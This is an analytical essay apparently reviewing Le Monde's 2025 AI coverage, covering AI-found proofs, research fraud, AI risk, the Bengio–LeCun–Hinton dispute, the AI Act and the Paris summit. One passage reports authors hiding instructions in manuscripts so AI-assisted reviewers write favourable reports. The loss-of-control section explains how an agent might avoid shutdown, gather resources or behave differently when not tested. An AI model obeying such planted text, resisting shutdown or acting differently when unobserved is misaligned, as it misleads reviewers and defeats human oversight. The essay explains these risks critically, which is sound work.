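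Peyré, an applied mathematician, found only one result related to his research among OpenAI's 700 manuscripts. One of his subjects is the development of cells, where the hard part is often finding a mathematical question whose answer would reveal something about them. He has to talk to biologists about what they measured and what they can assume, and he would struggle to hand that over to an AI. He also thinks AI is still weak at asking good questions and at sensing which connections deserve attention. Collas makes a broader claim, that theorems and proofs were only ever the "residue" of mathematics and that its real product is human understanding. Better models can't refute that claim, because it concerns what mathematics is for, but they could overcome the limits Peyré describes. He admits that a year and a half earlier he was far from imagining that the models would progress this much.

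### Zdeborova and the steam engine

The only researcher Larousserie quotes in the sidebar is Lenka Zdeborova, a physicist at the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, Switzerland. She studies how neural networks work instead of building tools with them. "We don't know where it will end," she told him, because AI is advancing faster than the research into it. She compared it with the steam engine, which worked before anyone had the theory, thermodynamics, to describe it. She wants to know why a particular change to a network has an effect, whether one could do better, and what the limits are.

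It's a good comparison because the steam engine shows what a theory can add. Engines were pumping water out of British mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish his analysis of them until 1824. In its modern form, his result is that an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*c/*T*h of its heat into work, where *T*h and *T*c are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C and surroundings at 20 °C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. Hotter steam raises that limit, which better pistons can't do.

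Researchers have no such formula for neural networks. The scaling laws come from measurements, so they are closer to the tables of coal consumption that Cornish mine engineers published than to Carnot's limit. A language model also has billions of parameters, whereas a few quantities such as temperature and pressure describe steam well. This doesn't necessarily deter physicists, since steam has far more than billions of molecules and they handle those by working with averages, using the methods of statistical physics. Zdeborova's research uses these methods, and Hopfield and Hinton also drew on them, though Larousserie doesn't make the connection.

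She didn't know whether AI was changing the scientific method, but it had changed her daily work. She used ChatGPT constantly to answer questions, summarise texts and correct letters. The sidebar, which earlier warns about requests to ChatGPT, ends with this scientist who makes them every day. Such help can change a scientist's day without changing how anyone tests a hypothesis. It is harder to say whether AI changed the method of mathematics in 2026, because the standard for a valid proof is the same as before, but mathematicians are no longer the only ones finding proofs.

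### Fraud, paper mills and peer review

Models that can correct a letter can also write a whole scientific article, which connects AI to research misconduct, a subject Larousserie has followed for years. In 2016 he reviewed a book on research fraud by Nicolas Chevassus-au-Louis and wished its short chapters had said more about new problems in the way science works. In December 2022 he reported on misconduct in a chemistry laboratory of the CNRS, France's main public research organisation. Lobry, a mathematician, cited that article and, judging by an open letter from about fifteen researchers, thought the CNRS had handled the case badly. Lobry also argued that only action by citizens, informed by strong investigative journalism, would bring science under democratic control.

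Larousserie's fullest treatment of the subject is *Les inconduites scientifiques sont bien plus communes qu’on veut bien l’admettre* ("Scientific misconduct is far more common than people care to admit") (Larousserie, 2023), an interview with Ivan Oransky, a journalist who co-founded Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retracted scientific articles. Oransky says his database holds about 41,000 retracted articles, of which 519 involved France. Retractions had reached about 0.1% of the roughly three million articles published each year, and two-thirds of them involved misconduct. A retraction took almost two years on average.

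Oransky thought the true rate of misconduct was much higher, citing a 2009 study in which 2% of researchers admitted having cheated. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of articles and the other a share of people, and someone who cheated once may have published fifty honest articles. His other argument, that publishers act slowly or not at all, is stronger. He blamed a "perverse" system that rewards researchers for how many publications and citations they have. Some authors had suggested reviewers to a journal and given false email addresses that belonged to friends, or perhaps to themselves. "Paper mills" mass-produced imitation articles and sold places on the list of authors.

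Larousserie also asked whether the press should report on articles that have not yet been peer reviewed. Oransky preferred a news story that covers an unreviewed article and includes outside criticism to one that covers a reviewed article and includes none. By that standard, readers needed the warning about Stanford's Virtual Lab, but they also needed comment from an outside scientist, which the coverage lacks.

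AI doesn't come up in the interview. Larousserie returned to the sale of authorship on 6 May 2026, in a *Le Monde* article on people who buy a contribution to a scientific paper to improve their CVs. David Rochefort, a specialist in academic journals at the CNRS, cites the article's conclusion, that publishing fraud is becoming commonplace, in an interview with Larrouqué (2026) in *Les publications scientifiques à l’heure de l’IA*.

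Rochefort says that paper mills now sell AI-written texts as well as authorship, and that anyone can have a model write a series of articles about correlations in an open database of health records. Some of those correlations will be due to chance. Twenty unrelated measurements form 190 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold nine or ten of them will look significant. Reviewers are short of time and use AI too, so some authors hide instructions for the AI in their manuscripts to get a favourable report.

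Rochefort puts retractions at 0.2% of articles, twice Oransky's figure of three years earlier, although the two men may have counted differently. He also cites an estimate by Scancar and colleagues that 10% of published cancer research comes from paper mills. They used machine learning to flag potential paper-mill articles, so the 10% refers to suspected rather than proven fraud.

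## Reporting on AI risk and regulation

In the introduction to the February 2025 feature, Larousserie and colleagues ask how to make AI tools less error-prone and easier to explain. They also ask how to guard against misuse and "systemic risks" that recent progress has made worse, and how much AI harms the environment. The front-page summary adds worries about the autonomy of a superior intelligence. The journalists call these questions major and still open, and the rest of the feature answers few of them. They offer the questions as points to consider for the officials and companies about to meet in Paris.

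The list resembles the structure of *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (Bengio, 2025), an international report that had come out a week earlier and that the journalists cite later on. The report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It uses "systemic risks" to mean harms that come from AI's spread through society, such as lost jobs, dependence on a few companies, and damage to privacy and the environment. Larousserie and colleagues don't define the term, so a reader can't tell which of these harms they mean.

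### Errors, misuse and energy

Most of the errors the feature describes involve images, for instance when a model has to interpret a chart or suggest a meal from a photograph of a fridge. Larousserie and colleagues explain that many companies attach a vision system to a language model, which can cause miscommunication between the two. A few companies instead train a single network on words, pictures and sounds together, so that it links the word "dog" with a photograph of one and a bark. *Le Monde* had also tested Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which rarely produced usable shots. Characters were deformed and the story was incoherent, though some aerial views of landscapes were surprisingly good. First-hand tests are better evidence than a company's announcements, but the journalists don't say how many videos they made or how often the models misread an image.

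They leave out the best-known fault of chatbots, making up facts and stating them fluently. An invented date is harder to spot than a melted face in a video because it looks just like a real one. The omission matters more because so much of the feature is about agents, where small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a twenty-step task without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), assuming its mistakes are independent and it doesn't catch any.

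Explainability comes up only in Larousserie's own sidebar, where Zdeborova wishes for a theory of neural networks. Such a theory might explain why one design learns better than another, but not necessarily why a program flagged a particular patient's scan. LeCun's alternative to language models could make explanation harder, since it relies on representations that only the machine "understands", but the journalists don't point this out.

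Larousserie and his colleagues write almost nothing about misuse. They call generated photographs "very convincing" and praise the best models' spoken conversation, but don't mention faked photographs or voices. They come closest to discussing misuse with Suno, a song generator that they mistakenly call a video tool. In *Le Monde*'s tests, its fourth version was convincing enough to be worrying for artists. The songs had credible melodies, coherent lyrics and fewer audio flaws than before, although they often strayed from the request. The journalists quote no musicians and don't mention that the major record companies had sued Suno in June 2024 for training on their recordings.

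Larousserie and colleagues give no figures for AI's environmental impact, writing only that the exponential growth in resources is straining infrastructure. They could have made a rough estimate from DeepSeek's published figure of about 2.8 million chip-hours for training V3. Each chip draws up to 0.7 kilowatts, which makes about 2 gigawatt-hours, or the annual electricity use of some 400 French households. This estimate leaves out cooling, earlier experiments and the manufacture of the chips.

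It also leaves out everything that happens after training, which could easily be the larger part, especially for reasoning models, which give long answers. Cheaper training, such as DeepSeek's, doesn't guarantee lower consumption. The economist William Stanley Jevons pointed out in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places.

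### Agents and loss of control

The feature, which is roughly 3,000 words long, covers long-term danger in one paragraph of about 75 words, in the part about agents. Larousserie and colleagues write that agents are a key element of the dangerous scenarios associated with AI. Agents' autonomy and their ability to act on the web or deal with other machines raise fears of "losses of control with negative consequences". The journalists add that, according to the report chaired by Bengio, recent advances including o1 and R1 reinforce these worries.

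No other danger gets a paragraph of its own. Chinese censorship and the concern for artists each get half a sentence. The feature discusses errors at greater length than loss of control, but mainly as obstacles to a useful product. It gives little space to either present or distant harms because its main subject is how to make the systems more capable. The common complaint that coverage of AI risk neglects present harms in favour of distant ones therefore doesn't apply here.

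The paragraph is also vague about how control would be lost, so a reader may wonder why anyone would fear a program that buys train tickets. The usual argument is that an agent with almost any goal has reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire money, computing power or access, since these help it reach the goal. The agent needn't hate anyone or be conscious. Developers can try to train such behaviour out, but they judge the result by testing the agent, and a capable agent might behave differently when it can tell that nobody is testing it.

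Bengio and his co-writers defined loss of control as a hypothetical future in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They reported broad agreement that the AI of the time couldn't do this, but found that experts disagreed about the future. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but wanted to prepare because the harm would be so severe. In their brief citation, Larousserie and colleagues report the growing worry but leave out this disagreement. Bengio himself has since become much more pessimistic. In September he told Agence France-Presse that humanity was losing control, in an interview published by Boursorama as *"On perd le contrôle", met en garde le pionnier de l'IA* (2026).

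Two paragraphs before the warning, Larousserie and colleagues mention that some people imagine agents writing their own AI programs and so speeding up the creation of a superior general intelligence. The sentence also appears in large type on the page. This is the central scenario for people who worry about loss of control, because each improvement could help produce the next faster than anyone could check the results. The feature presents it as an ambition. It comes between Daudet's remark that using agents to write complex software would be like talking to a team of engineers and the example of the Stanford Virtual Lab, which applies the principle. The journalists don't say who "some people" are or how likely they think the scenario is.

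The passage on robots contains another hint of danger. Larousserie and colleagues mention a "more radical" idea, releasing robots into the real world to learn by trial and error. They call it delicate because the robots would have to live alongside people. A robot still learning how hard to grip could injure someone whose arm it is holding, a risk that doesn't arise when a program learns by losing games of Go.

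### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. They have since disagreed publicly about existential risk, the risk that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. All three appear in the February 2025 coverage, but it doesn't mention their disagreement.

Hinton appears only in Larousserie's sidebar, as a Nobel laureate. He had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and in December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. His main reason is that less intelligent beings very rarely control more intelligent ones. The percentage is a personal judgement, and nobody can calculate it from data. Still, even one sentence about his fears over the consequences of his prizewinning work would have fitted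 well in an article about AI's progress in science.

Larousserie and colleagues mention Bengio only as the report's chairman, and they don't quote him or anyone who disagrees with the report. Soon afterwards, he presented it at the École normale supérieure in Paris as scientists gathered for the summit. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, he warned that the frantic race between technology companies could have "harmful" effects.

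LeCun gets the most space, but only for his technical criticism of language models. TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a profile from his years at Meta, reports that he has dismissed existential risk. One of his arguments is that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He says evolution gave that desire to some social animals, and engineers don't have to build it into machines. The usual reply is that an agent without that desire would still have a reason to take control if doing so helped it do its job. LeCun answers that engineers can give a system fixed objectives and guardrails that it cannot override. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether anyone could specify those guardrails correctly, and check that they hold, before the system became powerful enough to do serious harm.

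The feature includes LeCun's comparison between AI and a cat, but Larousserie and colleagues apply it only to robots. LeCun has also used it against talk of existential risk, arguing that nobody needs to work urgently on controlling superhuman AI before someone has at least a hint of how to design a machine as clever as a cat. The comparison supports a claim about timing, since if language models are a dead end, the danger is further off than Hinton and Bengio think. It doesn't show that LeCun's preferred systems would be safe once built. He wants machines that understand the physical world and make plans, and an agent would need those abilities to escape control.

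LeCun now chairs his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). He still rejects language models as a route to human-level intelligence, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. His views and Bengio's have diverged further since the feature appeared.

### The AI Act and the summits

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and sets stricter rules for uses that could endanger people's safety or rights. It also puts duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that pose a "systemic risk". EGE (2026), a French business school specialising in economic intelligence, calls it the first legislation in the world to regulate AI systems. It would be safer to call it the first comprehensive law, since China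 already had binding rules for recommendation algorithms and chatbots.

Larousserie and colleagues don't mention the Act, although its first bans had taken effect on 2 February 2025, three days before publication. It would have given their phrase "systemic risks" a precise meaning. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so for DeepSeek-V3 the total is

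6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or about a third of the threshold. With all 671 billion parameters active, the total would be six times the threshold. The European Commission can still classify a model below the line as a systemic risk, but DeepSeek's efficiency was awkward for regulators as well as for its competitors. Computing power is easy to measure before a model's release, and it becomes a worse guide to what the model can do as training methods improve.

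The first international AI safety summit took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. Governments there agreed to work together on the risks of the most advanced systems, and the British government announced the scientific report that Bengio would lead. *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), published by Mila, the Quebec institute he founded, says that 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated the 96 experts who took part. Larousserie and colleagues cite the report without mentioning Bletchley, so readers don't learn that governments had asked for it.

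Stefanello (2025), writing for the think tank Confrontations Europe, describes the panel as a kind of "IPCC of AI", after the UN's climate panel. The comparison is only partly right, because governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas Bengio and his co-writers had the final say over their text. They could therefore write more freely, but no government had committed itself to their conclusions. Stefanello also mentions INESIA, France's new institute for evaluating AI and its security, which is a federation of existing bodies.

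The AI Action Summit in Paris, on 10 and 11 February 2025, followed the Bletchley summit and a 2024 meeting in Seoul. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Summit*, President Macron chaired it with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. The agenda had widened from safety to jobs, culture and the public interest. The feature presents the summit as a meeting where institutions and industry would continue to develop regulation. France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* (2025) announced that researchers, non-governmental organisations and artists would also attend, and put AI's "unprecedented opportunities" ahead of its challenges.

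The summit produced little regulation. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed a non-binding declaration in favour of open, inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't address national security sufficiently. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private, and promised simpler rules. Bengio called the summit a missed opportunity to take the risks seriously.

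SCAI's *Brief of Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* collects official announcements, including a partnership of governments, philanthropic organisations and technology companies for AI in the public interest, which started with $400 million. The environmental question from the feature's introduction was also on the agenda. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union launched a coalition for sustainable AI with about ninety other members, none of which had to accept a limit on energy use.
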